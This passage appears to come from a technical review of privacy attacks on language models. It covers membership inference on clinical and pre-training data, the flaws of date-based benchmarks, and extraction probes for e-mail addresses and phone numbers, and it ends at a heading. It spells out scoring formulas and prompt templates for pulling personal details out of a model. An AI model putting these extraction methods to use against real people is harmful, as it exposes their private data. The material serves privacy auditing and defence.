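Sarkar and colleagues tested synthetic notes that corresponded to real patients. They used two programs to extract up to 1,000 key phrases from each de-identified note. They then put the phrases in their original order and asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to write a patient description that included them. They trained the classifier only on these descriptions and tested whether an attacker could tell which real notes the descriptions came from.

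| Training notes | F1 score | AUC of the attack | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.69 | 0.75 | 37 points |
| Synthetic, 1,000 phrases | 0.67–0.68 | 0.73–0.74 | 35 points |
| Synthetic, 250 phrases | 0.66 | 0.71–0.72 | 32–34 points |

The ranges cover two versions of GPT-3.5. All the classifiers trained on 4,033 notes of up to about 3,000 tokens. The attack worked nearly as well on the classifiers trained on synthetic notes, although those notes reused only key phrases from the real ones. The new wording gave little protection because the synthetic notes kept the medical content, which the classifiers learn from.

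This does not refute the argument in *SoK*, since each synthetic note had a single real source. A generator that blends many patients' records might protect patients better. But a developer can tell little about privacy from the word "synthetic" alone, and needs to know how each record was made.

### Words that only one patient's notes contain

Taggers miss ordinary words that happen to be distinctive. Boutet and colleagues detected these with a simple graph that linked each patient to every word in that patient's reports. They counted a word linked to only one patient as an indirect identifier. For example, if "vertebra" occurs in only one patient's reports, it distinguishes that patient from everyone else in the data.

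They applied this to hospital discharge summaries of 795 patients, in which realistic substitutes had replaced the real identifiers. About 60% of the distinct words appeared in only one patient's reports, but these words made up less than 3% of the text. Half of the patients had more than 20 of these words in their reports.

A word can be unique in a small dataset without being rare elsewhere. Thousands of people have a problem with a vertebra, so the word "vertebra" would not help a stranger find the patient, but it can help an auditor test for memorisation.

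BERT-style training hides 15% of the words at random and teaches the model to predict them. Boutet and colleagues used the same method but never hid direct identifiers or words that appear in only one patient's notes. The model receives these words as context but is not trained to predict them.

In their membership test, the auditor has the training reports and counts, for each patient, how many of the words found only in that patient's reports are predicted by the model. A high count suggests that the patient was in the training data. The table gives the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

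| Model | Ordinary training | Direct identifiers masked in the text | Identifying words never predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.9% | 15.3% | 1.7% |
| DistilRoBERTa (smaller) | 13.3% | 8.3% | 3.1% |
| RoBERTa Large (larger) | 31.1% | 26.6% | 2.3% |

The results suggest that masking direct identifiers did not reliably protect patients from this test. Masking appeared to reduce the risk slightly for RoBERTa Large and to reduce it for DistilRoBERTa, but to increase it for BERT. The dataset has only 795 patients, so a 1% false-positive rate probably means only a few false alarms, and small differences could be due to chance.

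The new training rule reduced detection far more, to between 2% and 3%. However, the test counts exactly the words that the rule stops the model from learning to predict, so it was bound to detect little. An attack that uses the log-likelihood of the whole record might still succeed, because the rule lets the model train on most of the wording. Such an attack succeeded on the scrubbed court cases used by Lukas and colleagues.

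A misspelled surname that the tagger missed will usually appear in only one patient's reports, so the graph identifies it. If two patients share the surname, the graph misses it unless the developer sets a higher minimum number of patients. The rule also reduces accuracy only slightly, because the model can still use the identifiers as context. RoBERTa Large predicted about 83% of hidden words correctly after ordinary training, 79% after training on masked text, and about 50% after training with differential privacy at ε = 8.

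These differences may not matter for every use. When the researchers further trained the models to recognise obesity-related illnesses and smoking status, the ordinary model, the model trained on masked text and the model trained with the new rule all scored the same.

### Why replacing names barely changes a membership score

Vakili and Dalianis designed an experiment in which they knew that pseudonymisation had worked perfectly. They started with a ClinicalBERT model that other researchers had trained on MIMIC-III notes with invented names. They made a second copy of the notes, changed every name in it, and treated this copy as the "real" originals. The model had never seen the names in the second copy, so it could not leak them.

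Their attack compares ClinicalBERT with a reference model trained on medical research papers.

| Sentences under test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random sample of the training notes | 0.916 |
| Training sentences that contain names | 0.882 |
| The same sentences with every name replaced | 0.865 |

Replacing all the names lowered the membership inference attack's AUC by only 0.017. Vakili and Dalianis conclude that such attacks measure memorisation of a whole record, so they measure the benefit of pseudonymisation poorly, because it protects particular words. A developer relying on this test would conclude that pseudonymisation had achieved almost nothing, even though it had removed all risk to the names.

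Sarkar and colleagues accept the result but interpret it differently. They argue that a membership test is meant to find out whether a record was in the training data, so an attack that still works after every name has changed shows that pseudonymisation does not prevent membership from being detected. They also point out that the experiment used only sentences with names, whereas real applications use whole notes.

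The two positions are compatible because they concern different harms. Pseudonymisation protected the names but left membership exposed. Which harm matters more depends on the training data. Membership reveals little when a model was trained on notes from every department of a large hospital, so a high membership score should worry the developer less than a single leaked name. If the notes all came from one addiction clinic, a high score is a serious problem even if no name can leak.

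### Attempts to recover names and diagnoses

*Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that clinical models do not easily reveal names or diagnoses. The researchers replaced the name placeholders in the MIMIC-III notes with invented names and trained BERT models on the result. This simulates a hospital releasing a model trained on notes it never de-identified, so these models should reveal personal information more easily than any model trained on de-identified notes.

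In one test, researchers gave the model a sentence with a patient's name and a blank for the condition, and checked whether it ranked the patient's real conditions above others. It did no better than a list of conditions ordered by how common they are. A small classifier trained on the model's internal representations did no better either. Another classifier, meant to identify which names had appeared in the training notes, had an AUC of 0.508, almost exactly chance. Tests on text generated by the models were inconclusive.

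The comparison with common conditions matters because many intensive-care patients have high blood pressure. A model that answers "high blood pressure" for every name will often be right without having memorised anything about any patient.

Lehman and colleagues caution that their attacks were simple, that they tested only BERT models and that patients' names are rare in the notes. It is also hard to extract text from BERT, because it learns to fill gaps in text, not to write it. As of 2023, Vakili and Dalianis knew of no successful extraction of training data from a BERT model. Hospitals that now fine-tune models to write summaries or letters cannot rely on the BERT results, because researchers have extracted names and e-mail addresses from models of the kind they use.

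In de-identified notes, only the names that the tagger missed are still at risk. Vakili and Dalianis argue that multiplying the tagger's miss rate by the number of names would overstate this risk, because a model does not memorise every name it sees. A hospital can get a better estimate by finding some of the missed names by hand and checking whether the trained model has memorised them.

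## Membership inference on pre-trained models, from flawed benchmarks to randomised tests

The membership tests described so far worked best on models that had trained on small sets of records, often several times. Pre-trained models are harder to attack because they train on most passages only about once, and outsiders rarely know exactly what the training data contained. In 2023 and 2024, a series of papers reported attacks that worked on pre-trained models, but much of that evidence later turned out to be invalid.

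According to Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2025), in *EL-MIA*, membership inference began in genomics, where researchers asked whether one person's data had contributed to an aggregate dataset. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied it to classifiers, using datasets that included hospital discharge records.

### Six ways to score a text

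Membership attacks differ mainly in how they calculate each text's score. Attackers also use these scores to rank passages extracted from a model. Let ℓₜ be the log probability that the model gives to token t of an n-token text. In the table, a higher score always means the text is more likely to be a member.

The example is a text of five tokens. The model gives these tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.6. A reference model gives the same probabilities except for the fourth token, to which it gives 0.01. The compression program zlib shrinks the text to 25 bytes.

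| Score | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, with its sign reversed | (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) / n | −1.32 |
| Zlib ratio | (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) / compressed size in bytes | −0.26 |
| Min-K% | average of the lowest K% of the ℓₜ | −2.65 |
| Min-K%++ | average of the lowest K% of the values (ℓₜ − μₜ) / σₜ | −2.0 |
| Reference ratio | average ℓₜ − average ℓₜ in the reference model | 0.32 |
| Likelihood ratio | probability density of the loss score if the model trained on the text ÷ density if it did not | 7.4 |

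Loss is the simplest score, but a cliché or a standard disclaimer scores high whether or not the model trained on it. The other scores try to correct for how predictable a text would be to a model that hadn't trained on it. The zlib ratio does this with the text's compressed size, a rough measure of how repetitive the text is.

Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, on the theory that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities. With K at 40, it uses two of the five tokens. Min-K%++ also adjusts for how uncertain the model was at each position. Here μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability under the model's own predictions for that position. Suppose that at the fourth position the model gave 90% to some other token and 5% each to two tokens, including the actual one. The actual token's log-probability is three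 standard deviations below the mean. Suppose that at the second position the model gave 50% to another token and 10% each to five tokens, including the actual one. The actual token's log-probability is only one standard deviation below the mean there. The Min-K%++ score is the average of the two, −2.

The reference ratio compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same text. In the example, only the fourth token's probability differs. It is five times as high in the target model, so the score is (ln 5)/5, or 0.32.

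The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) trains many reference models, some with the text being tested and some without it. Suppose the loss scores average −1.32 for models trained with the text and −1.62 for the others, and both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15. A score of −1.32 is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely from a model trained with the text as from one trained without it. Another version needs less compute because it uses only models trained without the text. Banaei and colleagues point out that if this version uses a single reference model and assumes the same spread for every text, it ranks texts exactly as the reference ratio does.

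### Benchmarks that gave the answer away

To test a score, researchers need texts that were in the training data and comparable texts that were not. For models with undisclosed training data, they assembled both sets after the model's release. The most widely used set, WikiMIA, treats Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. The best reported attack on it had an AUC of 0.84.

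A page that mentions the summer of 2023 cannot have been in the training data of a model released in 2022, and nobody needs to query the model to work that out. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built "blind" attacks that never use the model at all. One of them simply finds the latest date in each text. On WikiMIA it caught 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. A classifier that looks at which words occur in the text caught 94.7%. Blind attacks beat the best published result on all eight datasets that the researchers examined, including these five:

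| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True-positive rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (excerpts from books) | AUC | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Project Gutenberg books | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
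| arXiv papers, one month against the next | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The last three datasets were not public, so Das and colleagues rebuilt them from the published descriptions, and those comparisons are less exact.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, examined the Gutenberg books, whose collectors had chosen members and non-members first published in similar years. A word-counting classifier still separated the two groups almost perfectly, because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the start and end of its files. After the researchers cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.89. The books added to the site later still differed from the earlier ones, with less old-fashioned formatting and fewer offensive terms.

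Das and colleagues found differences even between arXiv papers one month apart. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4", which was released in March, or a label from the template of a conference with a March deadline.

The published attacks may still have detected some real membership, but a high score on such a benchmark cannot show how much of it came from the model and how much from the dates. Meeus and colleagues counted at least ten new attack methods evaluated this way. Other studies used the same kind of data to judge whether unlearning or watermarking had protected privacy, so the flaw also affected claims about defences.

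### Tests in which members and non-members come from the same source

The obvious remedy is to split one collection at random before training. The Pile, a large public collection of text, already had such a split, and the open Pythia models were trained on its training portion. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6, except on code from GitHub.

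The same researchers then showed that the choice of non-members can change the result. Against the 12-billion-parameter model, the reference ratio had an AUC of 0.579 on Wikipedia pages. When they replaced the non-members with pages created from August 2023 onwards, the AUC rose to 0.796 with the same model and attack.

Duan and colleagues give two explanations for the weak results. First, pre-training uses a huge amount of text and goes through it about once. In a separate set of models, the attacks improved steadily as the number of passes over the data increased. Second, members and non-members overlap in wording, because texts quote each other and repeat stock phrases. On average, over 30% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members, and 77% of those in the GitHub non-members, also occurred somewhere in the training data.

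A researcher might try to separate members from non-members more clearly by discarding non-members that overlap heavily with the training data. When Duan and colleagues did this, the AUC of the loss score on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666. However, the non-members that remain are unusual texts, and Duan and colleagues advise against building benchmarks this way. Meeus and colleagues confirmed the problem by using their word-counting classifier, which had an AUC of up to 0.86 on the strictly filtered data.

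*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses a cleaner method that needs no held-out set. Developers shuffle the data before training, so the texts just before and just after any point in training come from the same distribution. The study took a Pythia checkpoint from near the end of the first pass over the data, and used texts from before that point as members and texts the model had not yet reached as non-members. Four blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51, so the two groups had no obvious differences.

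On this benchmark, none of six attacks, all run without a reference model, did significantly better than guessing on any Pythia model from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The loss score had AUCs between 0.506 and 0.513. With a standard error of about 0.013, the test could not have distinguished an AUC below roughly 0.525 from chance, so a very weak signal may have been present.

### Attacks with over a hundred reference models

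Near-chance results could mean that pre-training leaves hardly any trace of individual texts, or that the attacks are too weak to find it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, investigated which was true by running LiRA at a larger scale than anyone had tried. They trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture and 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model was trained on a random half of a pool of web text, so any given text was in the training data of about half the models. Most attacks used 128 reference models. Doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

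The attack clearly beat guessing, but not by much. For models trained in one pass on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It did not rise consistently with model size. The highest AUC came from a model with 85 million parameters and the lowest from one with 489 million. Repeating the training data mattered more than model size. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its data and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, for the same total number of tokens.

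So weak attacks explain part of the earlier failure. But the experiment favoured the attacker, who could train on the same pool of text and with the same settings as the target. Current models train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and the formula by Morris and colleagues predicts that simple membership tests get weaker as that ratio rises.

### A coin flip for each of 7,814 pairs

Banaei and colleagues avoided both the benchmark problem and the cost of thousands of models by building on a training run that someone else had already paid for. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 1B on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a final stage called mid-training. It published the data, the settings, the order of the texts and the checkpoint from before that stage. The experiment had four steps:

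1. The researchers collected 7,814 pairs of documents, mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The two documents in a pair had the same kind of source, a similar length and a similar difficulty for the model before mid-training.
2. For each pair, a coin flip decided which document to train on and which to hold out.
3. The researchers repeated the official mid-training stage in the official order, but replaced about 0.2% of the chunks of text with the chosen documents.
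4. They compared the resulting model with the institute's own, which had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from those chunks.

For each document d, they calculated the gain, which is its average log-likelihood per token in the new model minus that in the institute's model. The effect of training on a document is then the average, over all pairs, of

gain(inserted document) − gain(held-out partner)

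The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once. The researchers had searched all the released training data and removed candidates that shared 40 or more consecutive words with it.

The average effect was 0.0221 per token, so training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2.2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so a single exposure clearly has an effect. Recognising one inserted document is much harder because the effect varied so much, with a standard deviation of the difference within pairs (0.0309) larger than the average. Ranking all the documents by the reference ratio gave an AUC of 0.767. The test identified 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.19% at a 0.1% rate.

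These figures use the institute's run as the reference. It is almost ideal, and no real attacker would have it, so the researchers repeated the analysis with weaker references. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed to detect training on a whole collection, a test explained below.

| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official run, same data order | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
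| Official run, different data order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| None, loss only | 0.519 | 1.4% | – |

An attacker who can retrain the model from a published recipe, using the same data mixture, would do almost as well as one with the exact counterfactual. An attacker without a reference model learns almost nothing, as the best score computed without one had an AUC of only 0.566. This also helps to explain the CheckMIABench results. The loss score was close to chance in both studies, even though training had clearly changed the model.

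### Why unseen documents also became more probable

Much of the variation was unrelated to membership. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv papers, and training on them also made other arXiv papers more probable. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 per token, almost twice the effect of training on a paper itself (0.0232). Held-out Stack Exchange posts gained only 0.0066.

A single threshold for all documents must therefore be high enough to exclude arXiv papers that the model never saw, so the test misses many members from other sources. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of document, the test caught 52.0% of inserted Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Across all types, the share caught rose from 3.8% to 16.5%. Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its noise raised it further, to 31.4%. The exact figures are uncertain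 because each threshold depends on only a few non-members and the researchers added these analyses after planning the study.

The pattern matters for personal data because many texts about people are short and follow a fixed format. A booking note or a forum post may be easier to recognise than a long article. The experiment did not include such records, so this is only a guess from the Stack Exchange results.

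### How often a flag is right

An AUC of 0.767 sounds useful, but someone who tests a particular document wants to know how likely a flag is to be correct. As with the attack on a medical classifier by Sarkar and colleagues, that depends on the base rate, the share of members among all the documents tested:

share of correct flags = base rate × true-positive rate / (base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

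Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 documents with a true-positive rate of 3.8% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If half of the documents are members, the test flags 190 members and 50 non-members, so about 79% of the flags are correct. If 1% are members, it flags about 4 members and 99 non-members, so about 4% of the flags are correct. Banaei and colleagues also report that if 0.2% are members, about the share of chunks they had replaced, more than 99 out of 100 flagged documents would be non-members.

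Base rates are hard to estimate. A person who posted on a popular public forum might reasonably assume a high one, since developers collect nearly everything on such sites. For a private letter, the base rate is probably so low that a positive test result shouldn't convince anyone the letter was in the training data.

### Testing a collection of documents

Evidence that is too weak for one document can add up over many. The average effect in the main experiment was 0.71 standard deviations. For a one-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting it, the standard approximation gives

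number of pairs ≈ ((1.64 + 0.84) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.2

which rounds up to 13. When the researchers drew 13 pairs at random from their results again and again, the test detected the effect in 81% of the draws.

Each suspected member must be paired with a comparable document that the model definitely did not see, and adding more documents doesn't correct a bad comparison. Banaei and colleagues compared Stack Exchange posts with 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted into the training data. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time, because the model had seen other arXiv papers.

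One person's writing can also be a collection. Someone who has posted a hundred times on a forum is easier to detect than someone who has posted once, as long as an auditor can find comparable posts that were not in the training data. That could be difficult, because a developer who collected posts from the forum probably collected all of them.

### Repeated documents and later training

Individual documents are much easier to detect when they are repeated in the training data. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test by Banaei and colleagues caught 6% of the arXiv papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. Each level had only about 100 pairs, so one or two held-out papers determined the threshold. Even with eight copies, only 13% of flagged papers would be members if 0.2% of the candidates were members.

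These copies were whole documents, so the results do not show how exposed a phone number is when it appears in eight different messages. The model is trained on that number eight times but on each message only once.

After the official post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect remained, but the AUC of the test for individual documents fell from 0.767 to 0.697. The correlation between a pair's effect before and after post-training was only 0.32, so a document that is easy to detect in the base model may be hard to detect in the chat model made from it. Stack Exchange posts had been unusually easy to detect, but they lost most of that difference as their AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745.

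The study covers one model with about a billion parameters and one late training stage. Each inserted document also started at the beginning of the model's context window, which may have made it easier to detect than ordinary training text.

### Some kinds of text are much easier to detect

*OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger OLMo 2 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on data from pre-training, mid-training and post-training. It matched members with non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and text quality. A word-counting classifier could not tell the groups apart. Of 18 attacks, the best had an average AUC of 0.68. One of these was the zlib ratio, among the oldest and simplest scores.

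The average does not show how much results differed between types of text. On three sets of curated mathematics problems, the more effective attacks averaged an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else. For one of these sets, grade-school word problems, the zlib ratio reached an AUC of 0.99 on the largest model. Mathematical web pages and forum posts were no easier to detect than other text, so the subject does not explain the result. The number of copies in the training data does not explain it either.

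The benchmark also has a version without the matching, which shows that unmatched data can unpredictably make an attack look better or worse. On web pages about mathematics, dropping the matching raised the AUC of perplexity by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib ratio by 0.31. Across all attacks, the largest change was 0.42.

The 0.68 may still be somewhat too high. Shi and colleagues kept only non-members that shared few 13-word sequences with the training data, and a similar filter inflated the AUCs that Duan and colleagues measured. Banaei and colleagues also note that the benchmark does not match documents on difficulty. When they matched documents this way, scores that use no reference model fell to between 0.52 and 0.57.

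### Why a weak result does not prove privacy

An AUC near 0.5 from a standard membership attack is evidence about that attack on one set of texts, and does not show that the model reveals nothing about its training data. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the loss score had an AUC of 0.519 on documents that had measurably changed the model, and a good reference model raised the AUC to 0.767. An attacker with a better reference or access to the model's internal signals may do better than a standard attack.

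Better attacks also keep appearing. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares the fine-tuned model with a reference model over many short stretches of text instead of averaging over the whole. This caught 14.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier attack, so an auditor using the earlier attack would have underestimated the exposure by almost two-thirds. JetBrains' *Our Research on Membership Inference Attacks and Preventing Privacy Leaks* describes a version of LiRA that accounts for how the losses of neighbouring tokens are related. It detected up to 87.5 times as much memorisation as the ordinary version.

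The attacks also test for one exact wording. When Duan and colleagues replaced single tokens in training texts with random ones, the attacks classified nearly all of these texts as non-members, although a reader would learn the same facts from them. Banaei and colleagues measured only about a third of the effect when they trained on the source code of arXiv papers and tested on text from the PDFs. An auditor who tests original records on a model trained on scrubbed copies faces a similar mismatch, although in the fine-tuning experiments by Ertan and colleagues the signal was still strong enough to detect.

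Vakili and Dalianis found that whole-document scores also reveal little about particular names. To test for single details, Satvaty and colleagues further trained Pythia models on synthetic text full of personal details, then tested whether the attacks could distinguish a training sentence from the same sentence with one detail changed. The loss score, the zlib ratio and Min-K% did badly. A better score compares the log-probability of the candidate detail with that of several alternatives of the same type, such as other surnames. It worked best when the researchers scored only the words that follow the detail. Names that a scrubber missed could therefore be detectable in a model that passes an ordinary membership test.

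The gap that Noor and colleagues found between membership inference and extraction also remains with a stronger attack, LiRA. Hayes and colleagues saw no correlation between how easily LiRA detected a text and how easily they could extract it.

### What would prove that a model trained on someone's text

To show that a model trained on their diary or medical blog, a person needs more than a high score on a membership inference test. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that convincing evidence requires a known and low false-positive rate, meaning that the result would be very unlikely if the model had not trained on the text. Measuring that rate would require running the test on versions of the model trained without the text. Outsiders cannot do this because they do not know what else was in the training data, and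 retraining a large model costs too much. Estimating the rate from other texts instead has the same problems as WikiMIA.

Zhang and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that avoid this difficulty, one of which is a canary. Suppose a blogger draws one of 1,000 similar random phrases, puts it on their site and keeps the other 999 secret. If a model released later never trained on the site, each phrase is equally likely to score highest, so the published one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. With two phrases drawn independently for two pages, the chance that both score highest is one in a million. The blogger needs no information about the training data, because the randomness comes from their own draw, as it did from the coin flips in the OLMo 2 experiment.

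Watermarked text works similarly. The author makes small changes throughout the text according to a random key, and later tests whether the model assigns that version a higher probability than versions made with other keys.

Both methods require the author to mark the text before the developer collects it, and the mark has to survive sanitisation. A random string of digits is a poor choice because a scrubber may well delete it as an account number. Someone who did not mark their text can use the third kind of evidence, a long passage of the text that the model has been made to output word for word. This is convincing for a page of a diary, because no model would produce the page by chance, but much less so for a detail as short as an e-mail address.

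## Extraction probes and the problem of guessable answers

An auditor running an extraction probe tries to make the model output a particular piece of its training data, such as somebody's phone number, whereas a membership test starts with a record the auditor already has. A correct output does not by itself prove memorisation. Many people choose e-mail addresses that resemble their names, and a model that has learned this pattern can produce an address that was not in its training data.

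### Three kinds of probe

Suppose a developer collected this invented text from a castle's website: "Marta Oyelaran runs the falconry displays at Dunmoor Castle. Call 01632 960147 or write to marta.oyelaran@gmail.com." An auditor could test a model for the e-mail address by having it continue the original text, asking it for a detail linked to her name, or making an open request.

| Probe | Prompt | What the attacker must know |
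|---|---|---|
| True prefix | Marta Oyelaran runs the falconry displays at Dunmoor Castle. Call 01632 960147 or write to | The exact text before the address |
| Name | The email of Marta Oyelaran is | Her name |
| Name and another detail | The phone of Marta Oyelaran is 01632 960147, and the email is | Her name and phone number |
| Open request | Please list some personal email addresses. | Nothing about her |

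A developer who audits a model has the training text and can always use the true prefix. An outsider might get most of that prefix from a scrubbed copy of the record, which keeps the wording around each removed detail. A stranger looking for Marta usually has only her name. An attacker cannot use an open request to target one person, but the request may reveal the personal details that the model outputs most readily.

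### Generating candidates and ranking them

A model can continue the same prompt in many ways, so attackers often generate a set of candidates, score each one and keep the best, as Lukas and colleagues did in their reconstruction attack. Membership scores are an obvious choice for ranking the candidates, because the attacker wants the one that was in the training data.

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) tested how much these scores help. The test used 1,000 passages of 100 tokens from a public benchmark, each of which occurs once in the training data of GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model. The attacker received the first 50 tokens of each passage, generated 20 candidates for the other 50 and ranked them.

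With the best generation settings, ranking by plain log-likelihood put the exact ending first for 50.8% of the passages. The best of ten alternative scores reached 51.0%, while Min-K%++ reached only 47.3%. Model size mattered far more than the choice of score. The attack recovered 19.8% of the endings from a version with 125 million parameters and 70.6% from GPT-J, a related model with 6 billion.

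The benchmark's designers chose passages that are fairly easy to extract, so these figures are not leakage rates for ordinary training text. For harder passages, a larger share of the attacker's top candidates would be wrong.

Even on this benchmark, about half of the top candidates were wrong, so an attacker also needs to know which ones to believe. Membership scores were more useful here. Plain log-likelihood separated right endings from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.83, and the best score reached 0.88. That score compares how probable the ending is with and without the true prefix:

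score = log-likelihood of the ending alone / log-likelihood of the ending after the prefix

Suppose two endings both have a log-likelihood of −5 after the prefix. One is a standard disclaimer with a log-likelihood of −10 by itself, so its score is 10/5 = 2. The other is an unusual sentence with −60 by itself, so its score is 60/5 = 12. The model predicts the unusual sentence well only when it sees the prefix, which is better evidence of memorisation. But some of the AUC probably reflects the type of text, because a word-counting classifier that never used the model had an AUC of 0.64 on a larger set of passages.

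Phone numbers are much shorter than the 50-token passages that developers often use in memorisation tests, so a model is more likely to guess one correctly by chance. Al Sahili and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on Enron e-mails, in which some phone numbers appeared in one e-mail and others in up to five copies. Given the text before a number, Llama-3.2-1B completed it correctly 33.5% of the time if the number had appeared once and 73.6% of the time if it had five copies. The rates for Qwen-2.5-1.5B were 44.8% and 94.4%.

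Guessing does not explain the increase, because a number with five copies should be no easier to guess from its prefix than a number with one. But guessing could explain part of the 33.5%. An e-mail signature often lists an office number and a fax number that differ only in the last digits, so a model given one can often guess the other.

### Measuring how much of the answer is in the prompt

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of each answer the prompt had already given away. Their measure uses the longest run of characters that the prompt p and the target detail s have in common, after converting both to lower case and removing spaces and punctuation:

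overlap(s, p) = length of the longest shared run / length of s

For an e-mail address, they calculate the overlap separately for the part before the @ sign and for the domain without its ending, then average the two, weighted by length. For phone numbers, they compare only the digits.

Take the prompt "The email of Marta Oyelaran is", which becomes "theemailofmartaoyelaranis". The first part of Marta's address, "martaoyelaran", has 13 characters, and all 13 appear in the prompt. The domain, "gmail", has five characters, and four of them appear together in the word "email". The overlap is therefore

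(13 + 4) / (13 + 5) = 0.94

If her address were kestrel730518@gmail.com, the longest run that "kestrel730518" shares with the prompt would be "el", and the overlap would be (2 + 4) / 18, or 0.33. A model could easily guess the first address from the prompt, but it would be very unlikely to produce this one without having seen it.

The researchers then took only the prompts with an overlap below some threshold and calculated the hit rate, the share of details that the model output correctly. At a low threshold, this rate should stay above zero if the hits come from memory, but fall to almost nothing if they come from guessing.

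### What happened in 32 languages

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters. All three had trained on mC4, a public collection of web text, from which the researchers took nearly 49,000 sets of a name, an e-mail address and a phone number in 32 languages. For the true-prefix probe, they gave each model the 100 tokens before each detail and let it generate up to 15 more, choosing the most probable token at each step.

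| Model | Detail | Hit rate | Average overlap, hits | Average overlap, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | E-mail | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| | Phone | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 1.3 billion | E-mail | 0.75% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| | Phone | 0.19% | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 560 million | E-mail | 0.23% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| | Phone | 0.03% | 0.89 | 0.18 |

The largest model produced 527 of the e-mail addresses, or 1.08%. When the researchers kept only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the hit rate fell to nearly zero in every language. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or neighbouring extension that differed by a digit or two. Half of the largest model's correct phone numbers were French, because the French pages contained many such near-duplicates.

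Probes with only a name, or a name and one other detail, succeeded even less often. Across six prompt templates, the largest model gave the right e-mail address 172 times, a hit rate of 0.06%. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, and the part before the @ sign was usually the person's name. In languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, these probes worked only when the name was in Latin letters. The few correct phone numbers were all Russian, and in every case the e-mail address in the prompt contained the number's digits.

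The researchers also repeated the probes with 16,826 records whose e-mail addresses did not occur in the training data. At every level of overlap, the models guessed these unseen details about as often as they produced details from training. This is the study's best evidence against memorisation, which would have made the hit rate higher for training records.

A low hit rate after overlap filtering doesn't prove that the discarded hits were guesses. The filter discards an address such as marta.oyelaran@gmail.com because the model could have guessed it, even if the model had in fact memorised it. The comparison with unseen records gives evidence about the discarded hits, but only on average, and with a few hundred hits it could miss a small difference.

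A few hits also survive the filter. The largest model's correct outputs include a Belarusian e-mail address with no overlap, an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20 and a Swedish one with 0.33. These may be widely published contact details, or they may belong to private individuals whose details the model memorised.

For the open requests, the researchers generated about 328 million tokens per model. The largest model's output contained 140 real e-mail addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. The other probes recovered none of these. Luo and colleagues consider this leakage negligible, partly because many of the addresses were generic ones beginning with "info" or "service". The phone numbers are harder to interpret because a model that writes very many plausible numbers will produce some real ones by chance, and the researchers do not estimate how many.

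### Why other studies find much more leakage

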